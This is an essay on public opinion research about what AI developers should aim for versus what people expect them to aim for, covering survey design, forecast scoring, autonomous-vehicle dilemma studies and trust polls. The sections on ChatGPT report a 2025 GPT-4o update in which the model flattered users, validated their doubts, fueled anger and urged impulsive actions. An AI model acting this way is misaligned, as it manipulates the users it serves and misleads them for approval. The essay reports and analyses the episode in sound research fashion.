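# What the public expects AI developers to optimize, and whether those expectations can guide AI governance

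## What does it mean to predict what AI developers will optimize?

AI developers are companies that build artificial intelligence systems and put them into use, such as OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. People can have opinions about both what a developer should aim for and what it will aim for. For example, a pollster could ask how much OpenAI *should* aim to increase the time people spend in ChatGPT, and how much it *will* aim to increase it over the next year. Someone can answer "not at all" to the first question and "a great deal" to the second without contradiction.

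In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says its goal is not to hold people's attention, and that it cares more about whether they leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced plans to test ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest tiers, the company makes a flatter promise: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Readers had some reason to hesitate to believe this. Tubefilter (2026) recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Harvard audience in October 2024 that ads "sort of somewhat fundamentally misalign" the user's incentives with the company's, and had called them a last resort.

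A developer incentive is a reward or pressure, such as revenue, competition, reputation or law, that pushes a developer towards an aim. Ad revenue, for example, gives a company a reason to increase the time people spend in its app, because more time means more chances to show ads. Companies sometimes resist their incentives instead of adopting the aims they encourage, so predicting what OpenAI will aim for partly means guessing how long it will resist the incentive of ad revenue.

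### Two levels of "optimize"

Engineers use "optimize" to mean adjusting a system to raise or lower some measured quantity. In the looser business sense, a company optimizes for revenue or safety when it makes decisions with that goal in mind. The quantity that engineers optimize can differ from the company's goal, and the best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

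OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such a model. Engineers train a base model further on examples of ideal responses, then apply reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal shapes the model's behavior.

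For the April update, OpenAI added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) in check. The new model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, so the training measure rewarded behavior that conflicted with the company's stated goal. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

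The episode involved a company decision as well as a training accident. Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, while trials with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. OpenAI went with the users, and later said that was the wrong call. The episode alone doesn't show whether the company wanted to please its customers or wanted to help them and misread the test results.

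Users disagree about why chatbots flatter them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a 2026 study, some users described the flattery as a side effect of training on human ratings, while others saw it as a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. A survey question that asked only what OpenAI "optimizes for" would group these answers together, even though the first is about a reward signal and the second is about a corporate goal.

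A company can also pursue a goal that it does not train its model on. OpenAI stated in its January 2026 advertising principles that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps to that, it can pursue ad revenue without changing the measure it trains the model on.

People also make predictions about the model itself. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked laboratory subjects to make a series of economic choices and to predict what a generative AI would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was substantially closer to the average human choice than to the AI's actual choice, so people overestimated how closely the AI's choices would match human ones. People could be poor at predicting a model's choices and still be decent judges of the company that sells it. For governance, the company's goal probably matters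 more, because engineers can change the reward signal between updates and the goal guides what they change it to.

### "Should," "will" and the gap between them

The distinction between normative and predictive expectations predates the AI debate, and researchers who study satisfaction with public services have used it for years. Morten Hjortskov, a political scientist at Aarhus University, explains it in a doctoral dissertation, using political scientist Oliver James's definition of expectations as judgments of what people think "either will or should happen." Applied to AI, a normative expectation is what a person thinks developers should aim for, and a predictive expectation is what the person thinks they will aim for. The expectation gap is the "should" answer minus the "will" answer on the same scale.

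Suppose the scale runs from 1 (not an aim at all) to 7 (the overriding aim). A respondent rates "increase time spent in the chatbot" 2 for "should" and 6 for "will," a gap of −4, and rates "protect users' mental health" 7 and 3, a gap of +4. The respondent is disappointed in both cases, and the sign shows only whether they expect too much of something or too little. Averaging the two gaps gives zero, even though the respondent is unhappy with the company. A shareholder who thinks that OpenAI should put profit first, and will, also has a gap of zero, but in this case because they expect the company to do what they want.

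On one view that Hjortskov reports, people have "low expectations" when their "will" answer is well below their "should" answer, no matter how high or low the "will" answer is by itself.

Hjortskov's *Interpreting expectations* (2020) tested whether citizens distinguish what should happen from what will happen, using 1,591 Americans from an online labor market. In one experiment, participants read a description of a fictional town meant to either raise or lower their expectations of its services. Across the whole experiment, *Supplement for Interpreting expectations* reports averages of 5.14 for "should" answers and 3.70 for "will" answers on seven-point scales. The difference of 1.44 isn't an expectation gap as defined here, because the two questions were worded differently and partly different people answered them. The more useful result is that the descriptions affected "will" answers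 much more than "should" answers. "Will" answers were 1.8 points higher among people who read the favorable description than among those who read the unfavorable one. For "should" answers, the difference was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Hjortskov also showed people a standard survey question about their past "expectations" of local garbage collection, which researchers use to measure predictions, and asked how they understood it. 65.6% read it as a question about what the service should be like. Adding a "should" question next to the "will" question didn't solve the problem. Among people who had read the unfavorable description, it raised the "will" answers by about 0.4 points, which would make the measured gap between the two look smaller than it is. A question that says "will," names a date and avoids the word "expect" is probably less likely to be misread.

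The same ambiguity runs through research on AI. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveys Germans and Americans about which features they want in AI systems that moderate content, so despite its title it covers only what people think AI should do. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) separates what people think will happen from what they want to happen. Respondents rated "AI is misused by criminals" at +67.7% for how much they expected it and −66.1% for how they valued it. But those ratings concern what will happen with AI rather than what its developers are trying to do. Surveys about self-driving cars come closer to the pair of questions about ChatGPT.

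### Trust, perceived motive and worry

Because few surveys ask both questions, writers on public opinion tend to use whatever substitutes are available, and three are common.

One is trust in AI companies, a general willingness to rely on them. In February Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how much confidence they had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly." Some 59% answered "not too much" or "none." For many respondents this may reflect a wide expectation gap, but people can also lack confidence in a company because they think it means well but can't control its product. The question also lets each person decide what "responsibly" means, so the answers don't show what respondents think developers should optimize.

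Perceived motive is the reason a person gives for what a company does now. In May, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for various purposes. 78% said yes to "give themselves more power" and 71% to "make scientific and medical advancements", so many people must have said yes to both. The question did not ask people to rank these purposes or predict future ones. Someone who thinks a company is seeking power today might expect a new law to change its aims by next year. The poll did ask for a prediction about government policy, which 67% thought probably or certainly would not make sure that AI is used appropriately.

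General worry about AI is even further from a prediction about what developers will optimize. In June, 52% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited. The question doesn't mention companies. A parent who fears scammers with voice-cloning software but thinks the big developers are doing their honest best would give the same answer as someone who thinks those developers are dishonest.

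### How to score a prediction

A prediction can turn out right or wrong only if it has a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for deciding whether it came true. Sometimes a public event provides the answer. For *2026 Predictions* (2026), Verasight asked 2,000 American adults who would win the Grammy award for album of the year, and the winner announced at the ceremony determines which predictions were right.

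No scheduled event will settle the prediction "OpenAI will optimize ChatGPT for time spent." It could resolve "yes" if a court filing or the company's own documents show, by a certain date, that time spent was a training reward or a condition for launching updates. That test is close to what the words mean, but it resolves "no" whenever the evidence stays hidden. Another test is whether the company has deleted its promise not to do this from its advertising principles. Anyone can verify that, though it tests the company's wording more than its conduct. Whoever makes the prediction also needs to settle beforehand whether tracking return visits counts. OpenAI acknowledges paying attention to whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and a critic who counts return visits as engagement could declare the prediction true on the day it was made.

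With a criterion in place, forecasters can state probabilities and an examiner can score them. The usual tool is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A hypothetical respondent gives an 80% chance that a chatbot maker will introduce ads within a year, and it does. The same respondent gives a 30% chance that the company will publish its reward signals, and it doesn't. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the respondent's score is their average, 0.065. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A person who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

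Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score (lower is better) is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 100%.

The score depends on two skills, calibration and discrimination. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is how well their forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that don't. Suppose AI companies make 100 promises and will break 30 of them. Anna gives every promise a 30% chance of being broken. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts contain no information about *which* promises are in danger, and they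 score 0.21. Ben gives a 60% chance to each promise that will be broken and 40% to each one that will be kept. He is poorly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, and his forecasts score a better 0.16. A regulator with a small staff would find Ben's forecasts much more useful. A public that assumes the worst of every developer is more like Anna, and could be right most of the time without identifying which company needs watching.

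Most polls don't collect probabilities, so when 78% of a sample says yes, that isn't a forecast with a probability of 78%. Nearly everybody in the population might be mildly inclined to say yes, or a convinced majority might disagree with an equally convinced minority.

### What an expectation could be a signal of

Suppose a government learned that most people expect AI developers to put engagement ahead of users' welfare. It could take that as evidence about three different things.

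The public's predictions might be evidence of what developers will do. This is the use that needs resolution criteria and Brier scores. Discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't, matters most where the government hopes for early warning of an accountability failure, in which a developer breaks a commitment or causes harm and no one is made to answer for it in time.

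People's predictions might instead be evidence of what the public will demand. Demand for regulation means stated support for binding rules on AI developers, or political action to obtain them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a typical survey question on this, and 68% of US adults in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Predictions can be evidence of demand even if they are inaccurate, provided that people with a wider expectation gap go on to support binding rules more than otherwise similar people do. That comparison has to account for party, because 80% of Democrats thought the government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans.

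Public expectations might also be evidence of how the public will behave, especially whether people will use AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how often people had used AI in the past month, and 21% said never. A fair test would record expectations first and usage later, in the same people. The center interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, as such a test requires, but its AI questions didn't cover developers' aims. People who want more government action may still use AI heavily. Among the heaviest users, 63% thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI at all.

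So the public's predictions can be wrong about developers and still help forecast politics. Suppose most voters become convinced that OpenAI will abandon its promise about time spent, but the company keeps it for a decade. The voters were wrong, but if they spent those years pressing for a law on addictive design, a legislator who had read the polls would have expected that pressure. The pressure might even be why their prediction failed, if the law passed and the company complied with it.

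## How far apart are "should" and "will" when the same people are asked both?

The best evidence so far comes from questions about self-driving cars. In 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked both questions of American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and published the results in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). In the first of six studies, participants imagined a self-driving car with one passenger and ten pedestrians suddenly in its path. The car could stay on course and kill the pedestrians, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger.

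The 182 participants used a slider to indicate the most moral way to program such cars. At 0 the car would always protect its passenger, and at 100 it would minimize casualties. Their median answer was 85. When they used the same scale to predict how real future cars would be programmed, the median was 70.

The medians are 15 points apart, but the median prediction of 70 is still well toward the casualty-minimizing end of the scale. The typical participant therefore expected future cars to come close to doing what participants thought was right. Bonnefon and colleagues pointed out that this gap is the reverse of the science-fiction worry that machines will sacrifice individuals too readily.

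The article also reports that 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, while 67% thought future cars would be programmed to do this. Some of the nine-point difference may arise because participants were judging the right action in one crash but predicting the design of a whole class of cars. Someone could think that swerving is the more moral act and still object to writing it into the software in advance. The slider ratings avoid this problem because both are about programming.

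### How many people see a gap?

*Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, describes a survey of 201 people. It appears to be the same study before the researchers dropped participants who failed an attention check, which typically removed about a tenth of a sample. In this version, 75% thought the moral course was to swerve, and 65% predicted that driverless cars would be programmed to do so.

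The researchers compared the two percentages with McNemar's test, which ignores everyone who gave the same answer twice and looks only at those who switched. If *b* people think the car should swerve but won't, and *c* people think it shouldn't but will, the basic form of the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and the result was 6.7. That is enough to work out roughly how many people switched. Ten percent of 201 is about 20 people, so *b* − *c* is about 20, and *b* + *c* has to be about 60. So around 40 people thought cars would fall short of what they should do, and around 20 thought cars would be *more* self-sacrificing than they should be. Rounding in the published percentages could move either number by ten or so. The other 140, about seven in ten, gave matching answers, so on the yes-or-no questions most participants had no gap at all.

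Medians can't reveal this kind of mixture. Suppose only three people had used the sliders:

| | "Should" | "Will" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Dev | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| Erin | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| Median | 85 | 70 | 0 |
| Mean | 75 | 66.7 | 8.3 |

The medians for "should" and "will" match those in the real study and are 15 points apart, but nobody in the group has a gap of 15. Carla expects exactly what she wants, Dev expects something much worse, and Erin thinks cars will go too far in protecting pedestrians. The medians hide this because each is the middle person's answer, and that person is Dev for "should" but Erin for "will."

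Unlike the difference between two medians, the difference between two means always equals the average individual difference when the same people answer both questions. The 2015 version is therefore more informative than the published one, because it gives means. On a scale from −50 to +50, the average was +24 for what was morally appropriate and +8 for how future cars would be programmed, equivalent to 74 and 58 on the published scale. The average individual gap was therefore 16 points, close to the gap between the published medians.

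The average doesn't show how much people differ. The standard deviations were 30 for the "should" ratings and 35 for the "will" ratings, about twice the size of the gap, so individuals' gaps could differ widely from the average. Bonnefon and colleagues released their data files with the article, so readers could calculate the share of people who expect to be disappointed.

### What the car studies measured

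The "will" question was about how future cars would be programmed and didn't specify who would program them. The researchers read the answers as predictions about manufacturers, but a participant could have answered 70 because carmakers seemed decent or because regulators seemed likely to compel them. The study therefore directly measured predictions about a product, and only indirectly predictions about the aims of the company that makes it.

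Bonnefon and colleagues thought participants had good reason to doubt that cars would be as utilitarian as they should be, because the participants themselves were more eager for other people to ride in self-sacrificing cars than to buy one. A carmaker that followed its customers' preferences would end up protecting passengers. People can predict this from the carmaker's incentives without thinking badly of the company.

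The 15-point gap could be slightly too small. Participants answered both questions in one sitting, and in Hjortskov's experiment on town services, asking a "should" question nearby raised some people's "will" answers. Mechanical Turk workers also aren't representative of Americans, so the sample is a weak guide to the country as a whole.

In the second study, 451 participants considered dilemmas in which the sacrifice would save between 1 and 100 pedestrians. When it would save only one, 23% thought the car should sacrifice its passenger. Approval was already strong at five lives and rose to about the level of the first study. The "will" answers also tended to rise with the number of lives, according to Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the article. So participants predicted different behavior in different cases rather than assuming that a carmaker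 always protects its customer. Predictions must vary in this way to distinguish cases in which cars will behave differently, but nobody has checked these against real cars.

The 23% figure also shows how much a gap depends on the case researchers choose. When the choice was between one passenger and one pedestrian, most participants thought the car should not sacrifice its passenger, so a manufacturer that protected the passenger would be doing what they wanted. With ten pedestrians at risk, protecting the passenger would go against what most participants wanted.

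### Whose instructions should a powerful AI follow?

Before ChatGPT's release, researchers asked 1,000 Americans about three imaginary AI systems, all much smarter than people: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. Participants considered five ways of setting each system's instructions. The company that built it could choose them, or the system could follow its users' values. It could also ask a wide range of people what they prefer, do what its users would do if they had a very long time to think, or weigh many possible outcomes and act to get the best result for society.

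"Whatever the company wants" had very little support for any of the three systems, and acting for the best societal outcome had the most support overall. Following the users' values was popular except when the system was advising a government.

Participants answered only questions about how a powerful AI should be designed and how much they would trust one with a given design. Their answers show that they don't want companies in charge of such an AI, but not whether they expect companies to be. The researchers described company control as the current default. They may well be right, but participants did not make that prediction, and some may have thought that Congress would step in long before anyone sold such an AI.

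The trust ratings can't replace the missing prediction, because they show how much participants would trust a certain kind of AI, not how likely they think such an AI is. Participants also rated the AI system rather than the company behind it, so the especially low ratings for company control are consistent with low trust in AI companies but don't measure it.

A prediction about a system that people have misunderstood is of little use, so anyone who adds the missing question needs to make sure participants understand what kind of AI it is about. In the first four pilot runs, participants' answers showed that they hadn't understood this, and the researchers needed a fifth version of the text to fix the problem.

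### Forecasts about sentient AI

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, by contrast, has many forecasting questions but few matching "should" questions. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025) analyzed answers from 2,401 Americans, collected in late 2021 and spring 2023. Respondents imagined a future in which sentient AIs, meaning ones that can be happy or suffer, are widespread, then rated six things about that world from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

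All six averages are fairly close to the middle of the scale. The highest was for the use of AIs as subjects in scientific and medical research (3.43), followed by exploitation of their labor (3.25), the importance of reducing the share of unhappy AIs (3.05), the importance of AI welfare as a social issue (2.94), the need for advocacy for AI rights (2.93) and cruel treatment (2.79).

None of these questions mentions developers. A respondent who forecast research use may have been picturing a university hospital, and one who forecast exploitation may have had in mind a warehouse that rents its robots. The answers are predictions about society in a world where sentient AI already exists, so we can infer almost nothing from them about what OpenAI or any other company will aim for.

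Some of the "will" questions also call for value judgments. Whether advocacy will be "necessary" in some future world, for example, is partly a question of what should happen. People who forecast more cruelty also tended to rate AI welfare as a more important issue (a correlation of 0.58). They may have thought cruelty would make welfare matter more, or some respondents may have given high ratings to everything.

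The closest items to a "should" question about developers were on whether there should be global bans on developing sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Support for the bans had no correlation with forecasts of exploitation or cruelty (0.00 for both). But those forecasts are about how people will treat these creations once they exist. Comparing "should" with "will" would require a forecast of whether developers will build them.

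A different survey includes a closer counterpart to the "should" question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 43% of 765 members of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience for its own sake, while 32% disagreed. Respondents also said what they thought AI developers should do about such systems. The difference between the two surveys' results doesn't measure the gap between "should" and "will", because the surveys used different scales and different people.

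### What the public wants and what executives plan

Just Capital, an American nonprofit that polls people about how companies behave, surveyed the public, investors, and executives for its *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). The public and investors wanted more than 5% of a company's AI investment to go to safety, whereas executives said they were planning on 1% to 5%.

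On that description, the comparison is between what the public thinks companies should do and what companies plan to do. This would be useful even though the public made no prediction, because a plan is decent evidence of what a company will do. But the accompanying chart's title refers to what companies "should spend," so it is unclear whether the 111 executives were stating their plans or their opinions.

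The next two rounds point towards a difference of opinion. In Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), 59% of the public wanted more than 5%, while 66% of executives called up to 5% appropriate. In its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), the public figure was again 59% and the executives' figure was 54%. That drop could be chance, since each round included only a little over 100 executives. "Appropriate" is a normative word, so the two groups are disagreeing about what companies should do rather than predicting what they will do.

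The samples are another problem. The executives worked on AI strategy in organizations with at least 500 employees, and the companies in the first-round interviews included a medical device maker. For most such firms, AI safety spending probably means securing data and checking purchased tools rather than deciding how carefully to train a new model. The public samples in the two 2026 rounds also excluded people who neither use AI nor are interested in it.

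Just Capital uses "expectation gap" to mean the distance between what the public and investors say companies should have in place and what companies are building. In its data, 64% of the public wanted advance notice of AI-driven workforce changes, and 27% of corporate leaders said their organizations give advance notice of layoffs. This compares what the public wants with what companies do, and leaves out what the public thought companies would do. The average guess might have been close to 27%. Subtracting one figure from the other isn't meaningful either, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of companies.

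Even a proper prediction about safety spending would currently be hard to score. In October 2025, Just Capital (2025) noted that the top AI developers and users had not disclosed how much they spend on safety. Without a published figure, outsiders could not check a forecast that a company will spend less than 5%.

Companies' published policies are easier to check. In March 2026, Just Capital asked 2,012 Americans to rank AI issues. Its *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports that the top three priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. A review of 1,002 large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, followed in August. Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 10% of them disclosed a policy explicitly about preventing harm, deception or manipulation. A published policy,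 like OpenAI's promise about time spent, is at best a rough sign of what a company aims for.

### The missing questions about AI companies

We found no 2025 or 2026 survey that asks the same people both what AI companies should aim for and what those companies will aim for, though one may exist. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several of the largest recent surveys, and its headline findings are about whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, how nervous people feel about it, and whether they trust institutions to manage it.

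Several polls ask a good "should" question that could be paired with a "will" question. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The matching question would ask whether companies *will* wait until then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, asked Americans what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, and 44% chose prioritizing safety over growth. A follow-up could ask those respondents whether they think AI companies, including Anthropic, will do that.

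Comparing the public with the people who build AI doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI researchers and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners opposed allowing companies to train AI on copyrighted material without explicit consent. The practitioners' views would be a poor guide to what developers will do in this case, because most of them opposed the practice and yet, as Loakman and Lin note, most large-scale training is still done with little regard for licenses.

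The car study's slider would be fairly easy to adapt. It could run from 0 (grow as fast as possible, whatever the risk) to 100 (put safety first, whatever the cost), and the same people could use it once for what AI companies should do and once for what they will do by a given date. But a single slider forces people to trade one aim against the other. That suits a case where a car must hit either a barrier or ten pedestrians, but someone who thinks safe AI will also sell best would have no obvious place to put the marker.

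## What do people think AI companies are pursuing now?

Questions about what AI companies are after today are easier to find than questions about what they will aim for later. The May 2026 poll by CBS News and the polling company YouGov put four possible purposes to 2,064 American adults. These are the percentages who said yes to each:

| Purpose | All | Democrats | Republicans | Under 30 | 65 and over |
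|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 78 | 83 | 75 | 71 | 79 |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78 | 83 | 71 | 72 | 80 |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71 | 70 | 79 | 65 | 79 |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68 | 65 | 76 | 68 | 68 |

Gaining power and replacing workers tied for first, but majorities of every group in the table also said yes to the more favorable purposes. The four figures for all adults total 295%, so the average respondent said yes to about three of the four purposes. At least 49% must have said yes to both power and scientific advancements (78 + 71 − 100).

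The order depends on party. Democrats said yes most often to power and replacing workers, while Republicans said yes most often to scientific and medical advancements and least often to replacing workers. The Republican answers are all within eight points of one another, and only about 600 Republicans took part, so their order could easily change if the poll were repeated.

CBS News (2026) described power and replacing workers as "top motives" in its write-up of the poll. But respondents did not rank the motives, so these were only the ones that most of them thought companies had. A respondent who thinks companies mainly want to cure cancer but also want some power counts the same on power as one who thinks they want only power.

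CBS also left out profit, the most obvious motive, along with holding people's attention and keeping AI safe. Someone who thinks the companies are pursuing profit might have said yes to replacing workers, since employers will pay for software that costs less than staff, but the results can't show how many people reasoned that way.

People do mention profit when they answer in their own words. In the same month, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked whether respondents had strong feelings about any of six AI companies. Those with opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether companies put profit ahead of the public good. But most respondents had little to say, because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Some of CBS's respondents presumably knew as little and formed a view of AI companies' purposes when they saw the list.

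### Why companies propose rules for their own industry

A month later, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults a narrower question about motives. It told them that AI companies had proposed regulations for the AI industry and asked which of four statements best reflected their view. Of the respondents, 43% said the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were primarily designed to protect the public. Another 15% thought the two motives were equal, and 33% were unsure or said they didn't have enough information.

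Among the two-thirds of respondents who gave a view, 64% thought AI companies were mainly pursuing their own benefit, 14% thought they were mainly protecting the public, and 22% thought they were doing both equally.

In Verasight's self-interest option, the companies would benefit by shaping rules to "favor established players and block competition." A cynical respondent might instead think that companies propose weak rules to head off strict ones, which would help newcomers as much as established firms. That respondent had no answer that fit well and probably chose this one anyway. The difference matters to a legislator, because the first suspicion is a reason to worry that the proposed rules are too burdensome and the second is a reason to worry that they are too light.

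People can also think a proposal is both self-serving and good. A company that already tests its models thoroughly might want a law that makes its rivals pay for the same tests, and a voter could recognize that motive and still like the law.

Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% choosing the companies' benefit, compared with 39% of those aged 65 and over. They were also less likely to be unsure (24%, compared with 38% of the oldest group). Among people who gave a view, the figures were 71% and 64%, so about half of the age difference comes from older people being unsure more often. In the CBS poll, young adults were less likely than the oldest group to say that companies wanted power. Together, the two polls don't consistently show that young people think worse of AI companies' motives.

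### Why users think chatbots flatter them

Both polls are about companies in general. ChatGPT's flattery is a more concrete case, because the many users who noticed it had to infer a reason for it from the product's behavior.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examines discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members and no affiliation with OpenAI. Three researchers searched the forum for 73 keywords related to sycophancy and kept material from July to December 2025, which gave them 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 users. They read posts and comments, labeled the ideas they found, and grouped the labels into themes.

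Some users blamed the model's tendency to agree with people on training with human ratings, arguing that raters give higher marks to answers that support their own opinions. Others thought the model had learned this tendency from human writing, since people often value agreeableness over accuracy.

Many users instead saw a business decision. They thought OpenAI wanted to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability, and one compared the flattery to features that social networks use to hold attention. Another pointed to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation begins. An earlier version for GPT-4o apparently told the model to match the user's tone. If so, someone at OpenAI deliberately asked for an adaptable chatbot, but may have done so for the reason stated in the prompt, to make conversations feel natural.

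A few users blamed themselves or other users. They thought the chatbot reflects its users, and that people who enjoy praise have trained it to praise everyone.

A user who blames the training method might think OpenAI was careless without thinking it was greedy. The two explanations can both be true, since the April 2025 update involved both a new training signal and a decision to launch despite testers' doubts.

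We can't tell from the study which explanation is more popular. To estimate how common each theme was, the researchers counted posts and comments that contained words from a list. They found that about 0.05% of the discussion blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on human ratings). If the percentage is of all posts and comments, that is around 70. The study has no matching estimate for the business explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their word lists might not capture every way that people express an idea, and a comment like "they trained it to suck up" could easily be missed.

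The people in the study had also noticed the flattery and cared enough to write about it, which may be unusual. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), researchers had 24 novices work with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, then asked if they had noticed any differences. The vast majority couldn't tell the response styles apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. Most ordinary users may have no theory about why chatbots flatter them because they haven't noticed the flattery.

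### How much do people trust the companies?

Pollsters ask about trust more often than about motives, and some of the trust questions are only loosely about AI developers. The question most directly about developers is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It found that 3% of Americans had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all.

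Quinnipiac didn't specify what people were trusting these leaders to do, so a respondent could doubt their honesty, competence or politics. Respondents may also think of the most famous executive when asked about "leaders", and someone who dislikes Elon Musk may have no strong opinion about the engineers who work for him.

In February, Pew asked Americans how much confidence they had in U.S. companies, rather than the companies' leaders, to "develop and use" AI responsibly, and 59% said little or none. The question combines developing AI with using it, but someone might trust Google to build an AI model and not trust an insurer to decide claims with it. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of the 5,119 adults in the survey distrusted the government's regulation of AI. So low confidence in companies is at least partly low confidence in institutions.

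The clearest trend comes from an even broader question, whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans trust them "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31% in 2025, which followed two years of gradual improvement. The share is still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans were the most trusting political group, but their figure also fell, from 41% to 35%.

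Gallup's "businesses" include any company that uses AI, such as a supermarket that schedules shifts with it. A 22-year-old whose job application was rejected by software might lose trust in businesses' use of AI without changing their mind about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Other measures of opinion have also worsened, though the size of the change depends on the starting year. Gallup found that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but almost the same as the 40% it found in 2023. Using Pew's question about concern and excitement, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, calculated that people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered the opposite group by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Worry about AI has grown a lot by this measure, but beliefs about what companies want may or may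 not have changed as much.

Other questions are about trust in the technology. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans didn't trust AI much or at all, while 35% trusted it at least a fair amount. Probably few respondents were thinking of companies. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026), 29% of Americans mentioned chatbots when asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, and 1% mentioned tech companies.

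AI companies don't have an unusually bad reputation compared with other industries. In Verasight's June survey, 37% of respondents thought AI companies did more harm than good and 27% thought the reverse. The figures were similar for oil and gas companies (40% and 25%) and much worse for social media companies (51% and 16%). Respondents viewed banks more favorably, with 20% seeing more harm and 38% more good. These are opinions about companies' effects, which may be unintended. But they suggest that low trust in AI companies should be compared with trust in other industries before anyone concludes that the public has a special grievance against AI.

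### Trust outside the United States

The evidence from other countries is mostly about trust rather than motives. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, found that 51% of people don't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. Of the trust questions here, this comes closest to motives, because acting in the public interest is an aim. But the question included social media companies, which had a much worse reputation than AI companies in Verasight's American survey, so respondents may have been thinking mainly of companies like Facebook.

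British people are more trusting when asked about the information chatbots give them. For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% for advice on personal relationships. The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and 59% had a university degree, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than the average Briton.

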